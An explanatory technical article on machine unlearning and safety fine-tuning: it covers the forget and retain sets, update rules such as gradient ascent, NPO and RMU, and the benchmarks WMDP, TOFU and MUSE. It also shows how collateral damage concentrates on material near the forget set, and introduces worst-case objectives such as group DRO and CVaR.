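# Worst-case and average retention objectives in machine unlearning and safety fine-tuning

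## Background: how interventions try to keep a model's other abilities

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of certain training examples, or a certain body of knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. Safety fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves, for instance so that it declines to help with dangerous requests. Both alter numerical parameters that the model's other abilities also depend on, so they can cause collateral damage, a loss of ability on material that the developer meant to leave alone.

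Developers use two sets of examples. The forget set contains the examples whose content or influence they want to remove from the model. The retain set contains examples they use during the intervention to preserve the model's other abilities. They usually measure average performance on the retain set, which can stay high even when a small group of abilities collapses.

### Why developers remove things from models

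One reason is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, reported in February 2026 that this is one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. Erasing the original record may not be enough. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Copyright holders have also sued over training data.

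The direct remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. In practice, this is too expensive for a large language model, which learns to predict the next word from huge text collections. Requests also keep coming. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that two people who ask a month apart need two separate removals, because the GDPR sets a 30-day deadline. Most research therefore concerns approximate methods, which adjust the trained model.

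The other main reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want a model that can no longer answer questions about synthesizing anthrax but can still answer questions about culturing yeast. The forget set is a sample of papers and web pages from a whole field, rather than particular documents that someone has asked to have removed, and the method has to generalize from the sample to the field.

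Li and colleagues argue for removing knowledge because the usual safeguard, training models to refuse harmful requests, is weak. A model that refuses may still hold the knowledge, and adversarial prompts can get it out. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, nevertheless place both refusal training and unlearning under alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages wanted behaviour by rewarding the answers people prefer, while unlearning removes unwanted knowledge or capabilities. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call making a model forget bad behaviour "behavior level" unlearning, though they leave it out of their benchmark. In both refusal training and unlearning, the developer has some examples on which the model should change and a much larger range of material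 on which it should not.

### The standard objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest mean loss over a dataset $D$:

$$L(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell(x;\theta).$$

Statisticians call this principle empirical risk minimization. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token (a word or word fragment), averaged over the text. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

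Unlearning methods mostly keep this form for the retain set $D_r$ and add a term for the forget set:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \;+\; \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta).$$

The forget loss $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has lost the targeted material, and the update rules below differ mainly in how they define this loss. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily damage to the retain set is penalized. Raising it keeps the model closer to its original state but limits forgetting. Developers generally choose $\alpha$ by trial and error.

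The retain loss has two main forms. The simpler one, which Lee and colleagues call gradient descent on the retain set, continues ordinary training on the correct answers. The other penalizes distance from the original model, whether or not that model's answers were correct. This distance may be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-word predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It may also be the squared difference between the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

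Either way, the last step is a mean over the retain set, so the second term is an average objective. In practice, a training run uses only some of the retain set. Maini and colleagues draw one retain example at random for each forget example, so that the compute needed for unlearning stays in proportion to the amount forgotten. In their smallest task, the forget set has 40 questions about 2 invented authors, and training lasts five passes, which allows at most 200 draws from the 3,960 questions about the other 198 authors. By chance, more than a third of those 198 would never come up.

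### The update rules

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest rule. Training normally moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the opposite step on the forget set,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D_f),$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $L$ is the mean loss defined above and $\eta$ is the step size. The idea is to run the original learning backwards. Since the loss has no upper limit, the rule has no natural stopping point. Maini and colleagues use the name gradient difference for gradient ascent combined with an ordinary retain loss, which is the standard objective with $\alpha = 1$.

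Random labelling trains the model in the usual way, but with random labels in place of the correct ones for forget examples. In the two-class case that Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, each forget example receives a new label at every step, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Averaged over many draws, this is equivalent to setting a target probability of one half for every forget example. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) defines the same rule for labels of −1 and 1. Developers can use random labelling alone or combine it with training on correctly labelled retain examples. For language models, the nearest equivalent is training on a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", instead of the true one.

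Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from preference training, a common way to fine-tune models for safety and helpfulness. Direct preference optimization, the method on which it builds, learns from pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, keep only the rejected half of each pair and put the forget set there. Their loss is

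$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the same quantity for the original model. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start, so examples that the model has already forgotten exert less and less pull. The parameter $\beta$ governs how quickly this happens, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the weight falls slowly. It is still about 0.18 when a whole answer has become ten billion times less likely, a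 point that a 20-token answer reaches once each token's probability drops to roughly a third.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used methods. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

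where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout and $c$ is a number that sets the strength of the push. The first loss drives all hazardous text towards one meaningless point, and the second holds retained text where it was in a frozen copy of the original model. If every forget text reached that point, the later layers would receive the same input for all of them and could not tell one from another. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues introduced the method, and their paper exists in versions that differ: one uses the name CUT and takes its direction from the contrast between prompts addressed to a novice and to an expert. Later papers, among them *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), describe the random direction.

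### The benchmarks and their retention scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to virology. It predates most work on unlearning in language models and has no forget set. Researchers use it to check what a model retains after unlearning, and they usually report accuracy over the whole exam.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. There are 4,157 questions in one version of Li and colleagues' paper and 3,668 in the version that Qiu and colleagues list. Unlearning should lower accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing. To measure retention, Li and colleagues report overall MMLU accuracy, separate accuracies for neighbouring subjects such as college biology and virology, and a score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Their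 retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, although they also gathered retain sets specific to biology and computing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still trains with Wikitext and measures retained utility by average MMLU accuracy. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, uses the same method, RMU, but with the competition's own retain set instead of general text.

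TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented facts, so researchers know where the model learned them. Maini and colleagues generated biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The models must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The retention score, called model utility, combines three measures of answer quality on three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, chosen so that a low one is not averaged out. With eight scores at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. But each of the nine numbers is itself an average over many questions. When 1% of the authors are forgotten, ruined answers about one of the remaining 198 barely change it. The harmonic mean is also used only for evaluation,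 and the training loss remains an ordinary mean.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. In its News half, Lee and colleagues randomly divide BBC articles into forget, retain and held-out sets. In its Books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same books. One of the six criteria is utility on the retain set, measured by the mean ROUGE score (the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones) on questions about the retained text. For gradient ascent and NPO, Lee and colleagues also use this mean to decide when to stop training. They stop at the first epoch in which it falls below the level of a model that never saw the forget set, or after ten epochs if it never does. The model could fail completely on a group of questions before the mean falls that far.

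These retain sets differ in how closely they relate to what the model should forget. Qiu and colleagues distinguish between a neighbour set, which is related to the forget set but distinct from it, and a world set of broad general knowledge. The fan encyclopedia is a neighbour set, and Wikitext is close to a world set. Within either, an adjacent group is retained material close to the forget set in subject, wording or the model's internal representation.

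### Two reference models

Damage to a model's other abilities is measured against a baseline, which can be either the original model before the intervention or a retrained model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The term "reference model" can mean either one. Zhang and colleagues use it for the original model.

The retrained model is the natural baseline when the aim is to undo the influence of data, because some abilities depended on the forget set and a model that never saw it would lack them too. Dolgova and Stich choose this baseline to separate losses that follow from deleting the data from losses that the unlearning method adds. Suppose the original model answers 80% of some group of questions correctly, a retrained model 72%, and the unlearned model 70%. The damage is ten points relative to the original model and two relative to the retrained model. TOFU and MUSE make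 retraining practical because the forget set enters only during fine-tuning, so researchers can repeat that stage without it.

Retraining a large model without the hazardous data is usually too expensive, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Work on WMDP therefore compares forgetting with random guessing and retention with the original model. During training, RMU's retain term and the KL penalty also measure distance from the original model, so they resist any change on the retain set, including changes that retraining would have produced.

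### Shares in the mean

Suppose the retain set divides into groups, such as school subjects or individual authors. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the examples and has mean loss $L_g$, then

$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r}\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta) = \sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The average retain loss weights each group by its share of the retain set. If the loss on a group with a 1% share rises by 2, the mean rises by 0.02, and a drop of about 0.02 in the loss on the other 99% cancels it. Any such exchange that also lowers the forget loss improves the objective. A group missing from the retain set has no weight, so only its overlap with other groups protects it. Average benchmark scores can hide damage in the same way. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally and accuracy on one fell from 60% to 25%, the level of random guessing, the average would drop by 0.6 percentage points.

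Minimizing the mean loss serves users best overall if each ability's share of the retention data matches how often people need it, because the mean is then the expected loss on a randomly chosen request. But the composition of Wikitext or a fan encyclopedia does not measure need, and unlearning tends to do the most damage to material near the forget set. It remains an open question how this affects small groups, and whether training should instead minimize the loss of the worst-off group, which is the simplest worst-case objective.

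## How unevenly unlearning damages what it should keep

The case for a worst-case objective depends first on whether unlearning concentrates its damage. If unlearning weakened every ability slightly and equally, the average retain loss would describe each group accurately, and no group would need special protection. Experiments on image classifiers and language models mostly find that damage is concentrated near the forget set. How concentrated it is varies greatly between unlearning methods, and plain fine-tuning on the retain set shows almost no concentrated damage.

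### Why damage collects near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich work out the pattern for linear regression, a model simple enough to follow gradient ascent step by step. The model predicts a number $x^\top\theta$ from a list of features $x$, and the training answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The forget set is one point, $(x_f, y_f)$, and the loss is the squared error. Write $r_t^{(f)} = x_f^\top\theta_t - y_f$ for the error on that point after $t$ steps. Each step of gradient ascent is then

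$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta\, r_t^{(f)}\, x_f .$$

The parameters only ever move along $x_f$. On the forgotten point itself, the error grows by the same factor at every step:

$$r_{t+1}^{(f)} = \left(1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2\right) r_t^{(f)}.$$

On a retained point $x_q$, each step changes the error by the forgotten point's current error times $2\eta\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. This inner product is large when the two feature vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular. After $T$ steps, the error on the retained point is

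$$r_T^{(q)} = e_q + \langle x_q, x_f\rangle\,\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\; e_f,$$

where $e_q$ and $e_f$ are the original model's errors on the two points. The last step is to square this and average over the noise. When the number of training examples $n$ is large, the average of $e_f^2$ is close to $\sigma^2$, and $e_q$ and $e_f$ are almost uncorrelated. Retraining without a single point barely changes the expected loss on $x_q$. The excess loss, meaning the unlearned model's loss minus the retrained model's, is therefore

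$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^{2}\sigma^2 \;+\; O(1/n).$$

In the main term, only the squared inner product depends on the retained point. Suppose that all feature vectors have length 1, the step size is 0.05 and gradient ascent runs for 20 steps. A retained point whose inner product with the forgotten one is 0.9 has an excess loss of about $26.6\sigma^2$. At 0.1, the excess loss is $0.33\sigma^2$. If 1% of the retain set has an inner product of 0.9 and the rest has 0.1, the mean excess loss is $0.59\sigma^2$, about 1/45 of the excess loss at 0.9. Running gradient ascent for longer multiplies all of these losses by the same factor.

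The inner product is a simple measure of entanglement, the degree to which forgotten and retained material share structure inside the model. But the derivation assumes fixed features, and training a deep network changes the features too. For that case, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, prove a weaker result. If an update $\Delta\theta$ shifts the internal representation $z_i$ of a forgotten input by $\Delta z_i$, then to a first approximation the representation $z_j$ of any other input shifts by at least

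$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j - z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the network's sensitivity to its parameters can vary from input to input. Inputs close enough to the forgotten one must therefore move. The bound leaves open whether distant inputs stay put, and whether a shifted representation leads to a wrong answer.

Random labelling affects neighbours through the same overlap. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression, where the model outputs a logit, a number that converts to a probability, with zero meaning one half. They assume more parameters than training examples, so that the original and retrained models both fit every retained point exactly. With one forgotten point and no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters), the unlearned model's logit on a retained point differs from the retrained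 model's by

$$\frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\,\bigl(z_T - z_0\bigr),$$

where $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the logits on the forgotten point before and after unlearning. Random labels pull that logit towards zero. If it falls from 4 to 0, a retained point with an overlap of one half shifts down by 2. A neighbour with the same label that also started at 4 drops from 98% confidence to 88%. A neighbour with the opposite label shifts by the same amount, but towards its own correct answer. Closeness thus predicts how much the model changes on a retained point, and the change can be an improvement.

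### Why retain fine-tuning does not protect unseen neighbours

Most practical methods also train on the retain set, which should repair such shifts. Dolgova and Stich prove that it does so only for the retained training points themselves. They consider random labelling together with training on the whole retain set, run to convergence with vanishing weight decay. Every retained training point then gets the same logit, on average, as it would from the retrained model. Now take an unseen point that is a combination of retained and forgotten feature vectors, $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, where the rows of $X_R$ and $X_F$ are the retained and forgotten examples. Its logit differs from the retrained model's by

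$$-\,\langle \theta_{\text{retrain}},\, X_F^\top v_F\rangle .$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the only retained point is $(1, 0)$, with a logit of 2, and the forgotten point is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Retraining on the retained point alone gives the parameters $(2, 0)$, the smallest that fit, and a logit of 1.6 on the forgotten point. Random labelling with retain training has to give logits of 2 on the retained point and 0 on the forgotten one, so its parameters are $(2, -2.67)$. At an unseen point halfway between the two, $(0.9, 0.3)$, the retrained model has a logit of 1.8 and the unlearned model 1.0. Confidence there falls from 86% to 73%, while the logit on the retained point is still 2.

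In this setting, a worst-case objective changes nothing if it only gives more weight to the worst retained training points, because every retained point already has zero excess loss. The developer can detect the damage only by measuring it on examples the model has not trained on, or by adding examples from the affected region to the retain set. Dolgova and Stich instead propose changing the training target for the forget set. They train a small network, the local teacher, on the retained examples most similar to the forget set and use its predictions in place of random labels.

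### One class among a hundred

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs with 500 training images each. It uses several methods to make a trained classifier unlearn half of the couch images (the forget set), then compares each result with a model retrained without them. The table gives each method's difference in accuracy from the retrained model, in percentage points averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would have differed without the forget set and applies that change.

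| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | All test images | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | −5.8 | −4.5 | −4.5 | +9.0 |
| Random labelling | −5.3 | −11.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −2.5 | −18.6 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −0.6 | −17.6 |
| Local teacher | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 | −6.6 |

Influence unlearning comes within 0.3 points of retraining on all retained images but loses 25 points on the retained couches. The deletion left 250 couches among 49,750 retained images, a share of 0.5%. A fall of 25 points on 0.5% of the data moves the mean by

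$$0.005 \times 25 \approx 0.13 \text{ points.}$$

Ranking the four standard methods by average retained accuracy gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy lost on couches. Fine-tuning has the worst average of the four but loses the least accuracy on couches, because its damage is spread out and affects couches slightly less than the rest. It also forgot the least, still recognising 79% of the deleted couches, compared with 47% for the retrained model and 71% for influence unlearning.

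The last column partly supports the theory about unseen points. With the local teacher, retained couches are within about two points of retraining, while test couches are almost seven points below it. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs. Random labelling shows no loss on test couches, contrary to what the theory suggests, although it too left much of the forget set in place.

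The contrast was sharper when 90% of the couches were deleted. Influence unlearning lost 81 points on the 50 couches that remained, which lowers the mean by only 0.08 points. Average retained accuracy fell by 2.1 points, so most of the total damage was in other classes, even though couches were hit far harder than average. Dolgova and Stich also repeated the half-class deletion for five randomly chosen classes. Gradient ascent lost between 28 and 43 points on the retained part of each class. Influence unlearning varied more, losing 2 points on roads, 3 on hamsters, 33 on sharks and 99 on oak trees. For oak trees the average also fell by 8.7 points, so in that case a developer would have noticed the damage from the mean.

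Dolgova and Stich used random labelling to make a small vision transformer unlearn 90% of the nines in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Average accuracy on the retained images fell by 0.4 points, while accuracy on the remaining nines fell by 64 points. Those nines make up roughly 0.7% of the retained images, so their drop in accuracy is enough to explain the entire fall in the average.

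When half of a class is deleted, the other half is the retained data most similar to the forget set. To see how far the damage spread, Dolgova and Stich grouped all retained and test images by how similar their internal representations were to those of the forget set. The standard methods differed most from retraining on the most similar groups. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, they removed every nine, and the digits whose representations were closest to nine lost the most accuracy.

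### Measuring damage at the boundary

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, propose a measure of nearby damage that needs no retained data. They call it OU@ε, for over-unlearning within a distance ε. It starts from forget-set images and changes their pixels by at most ε, in a direction that pushes them across the original model's decision boundary into another class. For each altered image $x_p$, the original model's probabilities supply a target. The forgotten class's probability becomes zero, and the others grow in proportion so that they again sum to one. If the original model gives an image 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer, and cat is the forgotten class, the target is 75% dog and 25% deer. The score is the average distance between this target and the unlearned model's output:

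$$\text{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x_p}\Bigl[\,D\bigl(\tilde p_{\text{orig}}(x_p)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{unlearned}}(x_p)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\tilde p_{\text{orig}}$ is the rescaled target and $D$ is a divergence between probability distributions. Ha and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and set ε to 0.03. A score of zero means that the model has lost the forgotten class and otherwise behaves as before near that class's border.

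To check the measure, Ha and colleagues removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested accuracy on the retained test images closest to it. On the nearest 2%, the original model scored 58% and a model retrained without that class scored 81%, probably because the original often mistook these images for the removed class. The unlearning method DELETE scored 74% on them and 94% over all retained test images, where it was within a point of both models. Six of the ten unlearning methods beat the original model on the nearest 2%, but none matched the retrained one, so whether unlearning damaged these images depends on which model is the reference. Gradient ascent did badly compared with either model, scoring 38% on the nearest images and 81% overall.

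OU@ε measures distance from the original model, so it counts improvements as damage. The retrained model scores 0.238, worse than eight of the ten unlearning methods, even though it has the highest accuracy near the forgotten class. Methods with very different accuracy there also sometimes get similar scores. Random labelling and a method called UNSC score 0.156 and 0.158, but their accuracies on the nearest 2% are 62% and 76%. OU@ε is useful for detecting change near a forgotten class when retained data are unavailable, but deciding whether the change is harmful still requires labelled examples from that region.

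### Language models: harmless questions in a hazardous context

Much of the evidence on language models comes from prompts near the forgotten subject. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the open model Zephyr-7B, using Wikitext as the retain set. They then altered ordinary MMLU questions in three ways and scored only the answers to those questions. The first test inserts forget-related content into the question, and the second places a WMDP question before it. The third adds a short cue, either harmless or close to a hazardous topic, so the two versions of a prompt differ only in the cue.

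After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 56.4% on plain MMLU, close to the original model's 58.1%. When a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, it scored 29.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The original model scored 55.9% on the same test, so the longer prompt alone explains only about two points of the fall. The losses were smaller on the other tests. The unlearned model scored 51.5% with inserted content, against 61.1% for the original, and 50.0% with a hazardous cue, against 53.1%.

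Ling and colleagues also give an example in which the unlearned model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. It answered the same question with gibberish after a preface about a biological safety review that included the word "biosecurity". A few words associated with the forgotten field may be enough to trigger RMU's push towards a meaningless point.

Here the damaged group is a kind of prompt. The questions and the knowledge they require are the same in both tests, so dividing MMLU by subject would not reveal the problem. A developer might accept failures after an openly hazardous question and count part of this loss as intended. That position is harder to defend for the chlorophyll question, since someone working on laboratory safety could easily write such a preface.

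Average scores were also a poor guide for choosing between methods and settings. RMU-LAT, a version of RMU with adversarial training, did slightly better than RMU on plain MMLU, at 57.5%, but worse after a WMDP question, at 24.6%. Ling and colleagues' method, RA², moves the representations of forgotten text towards nearby retained ones instead of a random point. It scored 56.6% on plain MMLU and 43.0% after a WMDP question. Cutting the weight on its retain term from 260 to 80 lowered plain MMLU by 1.3 points and accuracy after a WMDP question by 13.7 points. Someone tuning that weight by average MMLU would see little reason to prefer the higher value.

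The damage was easier to see on Qwen3-8B, the other model tested. There RMU lowered plain MMLU from 72.9% to 57.3%, and accuracy after a WMDP question from 73.0% to 44.5%. The drop after a WMDP question was still almost twice as large, but the average alone would have been enough to reveal a problem. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and one pair of hazardous subjects are a narrow basis for predicting how much damage is missed by looking only at the average in a larger model.

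### Language models: related facts

GONE tests the removal of individual facts, such as the director of a film, taken from public databases that store facts as links between entities. Dahal and colleagues unlearned them with a method called NEDS, which combines NPO with training on ten related facts that the model should keep. They then sorted the retained questions into quartiles by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten questions. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.85 in the least similar quartile and 0.75 in the most similar one.

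This is weak evidence that damage is concentrated, because Dahal and colleagues do not report each quartile's score before unlearning, and some of the gap may have existed already. Over all retained questions, the probability fell from 0.916 to 0.852 on Llama-3-8B. If the quartile figures come from the same run, the two middle quartiles must average about 0.90, above the least similar quartile, so damage did not rise steadily with similarity. The benchmark also excludes the most exposed material by design, since its retained facts must lie more than three links away from the forgotten answer. These facts cover a narrow range of similarity, averaging 0.48 in the least similar quartile and 0.61 in the most similar.

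Dahal and colleagues found a larger effect on RWKU, an earlier benchmark that tests whether models can be made to forget well-known people. NEDS lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%, while scores for general factuality and fluency hardly moved. For this experiment, they drew the retain set entirely from RWKU's tests of general ability, including factuality and fluency, so it contained no neighbouring facts. NPO alone left neighbour accuracy at 86.7%, but it also removed less of the target knowledge, lowering accuracy on the forget set from 79.6% to 69.7%, compared with 50.9% for NEDS. Some of the difference in collateral damage therefore reflects how much each method removed.

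RippleBench (Rinberg et al., 2025) also measures side effects on related knowledge, using tests built from existing knowledge repositories. Dolgova and Stich note that work on such ripple effects compares the edited model with the original, not with a retrained one.

### Finding the damaged group in advance

These studies all find that nearby material is at greater risk, but they measure nearness differently. Dolgova and Stich compare an image's representation in the network's second-to-last layer with the average representation of the forget set. Ha and colleagues use distance from the centre of the forgotten class. GONE selects its retained facts by counting links in a database and then sorts them by similarity inside the model. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, build a graph of the people and things that a source text mentions together, and use it to predict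 which forgotten facts will resurface. In the tests on Zephyr, nearness depends on what else is in the prompt. A group that is close by one of these measures may be distant by another, so a developer cannot use one study's results to decide what counts as nearby in a different model. Methods that treat nearby retained examples separately, such as the two-stage method of Cheng and colleagues (2026), still need a way to identify them.

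Dolgova and Stich offer a test that measures the damage directly, without retraining a model. The developer sorts the retained examples into bins by similarity to the forget set, then applies one step of gradient ascent on the forget set to a copy of the original model. The accuracy lost in each bin shows which retained examples are most sensitive to the change. The test requires only one gradient calculation on the forget set and one pass over the retained data. On CIFAR-100, the most similar bins lost far more accuracy than the others. This result helped Dolgova and Stich choose 1,000 neighbours for the local teacher, roughly the images with a similarity above 0.75.

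A developer could use the same test to pick out adjacent groups before unlearning begins, and could sort the examples by subject or type of prompt instead of similarity. The linear regression result gives some reason to expect one step to be informative, because in that setting the proportions of the damage stay the same however many steps follow. Other methods may behave differently. A step of gradient ascent would poorly predict the damage from influence unlearning, which spared the road class and destroyed the oak tree class, while gradient ascent damaged both by similar amounts.

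## Worst-case objectives defined

After sorting the retain set into groups, a developer decides how much each group counts in the training loss. The average objective weights each group by its share of the retain set. Worst-case objectives give more weight to groups on which the model does badly, and they differ mainly in how far the group weights can move.

Suppose a retain set has four groups, and an intervention has damaged them unequally. A group's damage is the increase in its mean loss relative to a reference model's mean loss on the same group.

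| Group | Share of the retain set | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.02 |
| B | 25% | 0.03 |
| C | 12% | 0.10 |
| D | 3% | 0.90 |

The mean damage is

$$0.60(0.02) + 0.25(0.03) + 0.12(0.10) + 0.03(0.90) = 0.0585.$$

Group D accounts for almost half of this figure.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution behind an average with a whole set of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, define it as a problem of the form

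$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[\ell(x;\theta)\bigr].$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set, which many machine learning papers call the uncertainty set. The supremum, written sup, is the highest expected loss over the set, or the limit that the loss approaches if no distribution reaches it. The inner problem is to find the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which a given model does worst, and the outer problem is to find the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The objective is the average loss if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the retain set's own distribution, and the loss on the single worst example if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible weighting of the retain examples.

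Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A developer choosing a retain set has a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance how often users will need each ability. The ambiguity set can represent the patterns of use under which the model should still work well.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary who reweights the data. If $P$ is the retain set's distribution and $r(x)$ is the ratio of an example's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$, then

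$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell(x;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[r(x)\,\ell(x;\theta)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[r(x)] = 1.$$

Training against the worst distribution means minimizing a weighted retain loss whose weights depend on the model's current mistakes. A group missing from the retain set gets no weight, as with the average objective.

### Group DRO and the maximum

In group DRO, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of $m$ predefined groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

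$$\mathcal{Q} = \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1\Bigr\},$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$. The expected loss on a mixture is the same mixture of the groups' mean losses $L_g$. No weighted average can exceed its largest member, so

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_{h} L_{h}(\theta) \;=\; \max_{h} L_{h}(\theta).$$

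Putting all the weight on the worst group turns the inequality into an equality, so the supremum over all mixtures is that group's loss. For three groups, the possible weights form a triangle whose corners are the single groups, and a linear function on a triangle always reaches its highest value at a corner.

If we measure damage instead of loss, the group DRO value in the example is 0.90. This value does not depend on group D's share of the retain set, so it would be the same if the group made up 0.3% of the set. The mixtures are still useful because they let an algorithm shift weight between groups gradually instead of jumping from one to another.

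With the maximum, a single outlying group can determine the value of the objective. To reduce that group's influence, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, propose minimizing the average of the $k$ highest group losses, which limits each group's weight to $1/k$. With $k = 2$, the objective in the example is $(0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50$.

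### CVaR: the worst fraction of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst given fraction of the data. It comes from finance, and it needs no group labels. For a fraction $\kappa$ of $N$ examples, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it by capping the weight $q_i$ of each example:

$$\text{CVaR}_\kappa = \max_{q}\Bigl\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \tfrac{1}{\kappa N},\; \sum_i q_i = 1\Bigr\} = \min_{b}\Bigl\{\, b + \frac{1}{\kappa N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i - b,\,0)\Bigr\}.$$

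The first form explains the name. The weights must sum to one, so the total is highest when the worst $\kappa N$ examples get the maximum weight and the rest get zero. The second form is easier to minimize because it is an ordinary average with one extra number to learn, the threshold $b$. At the best value of $b$, a fraction $\kappa$ of the losses lies above the threshold, with any ties split as needed.

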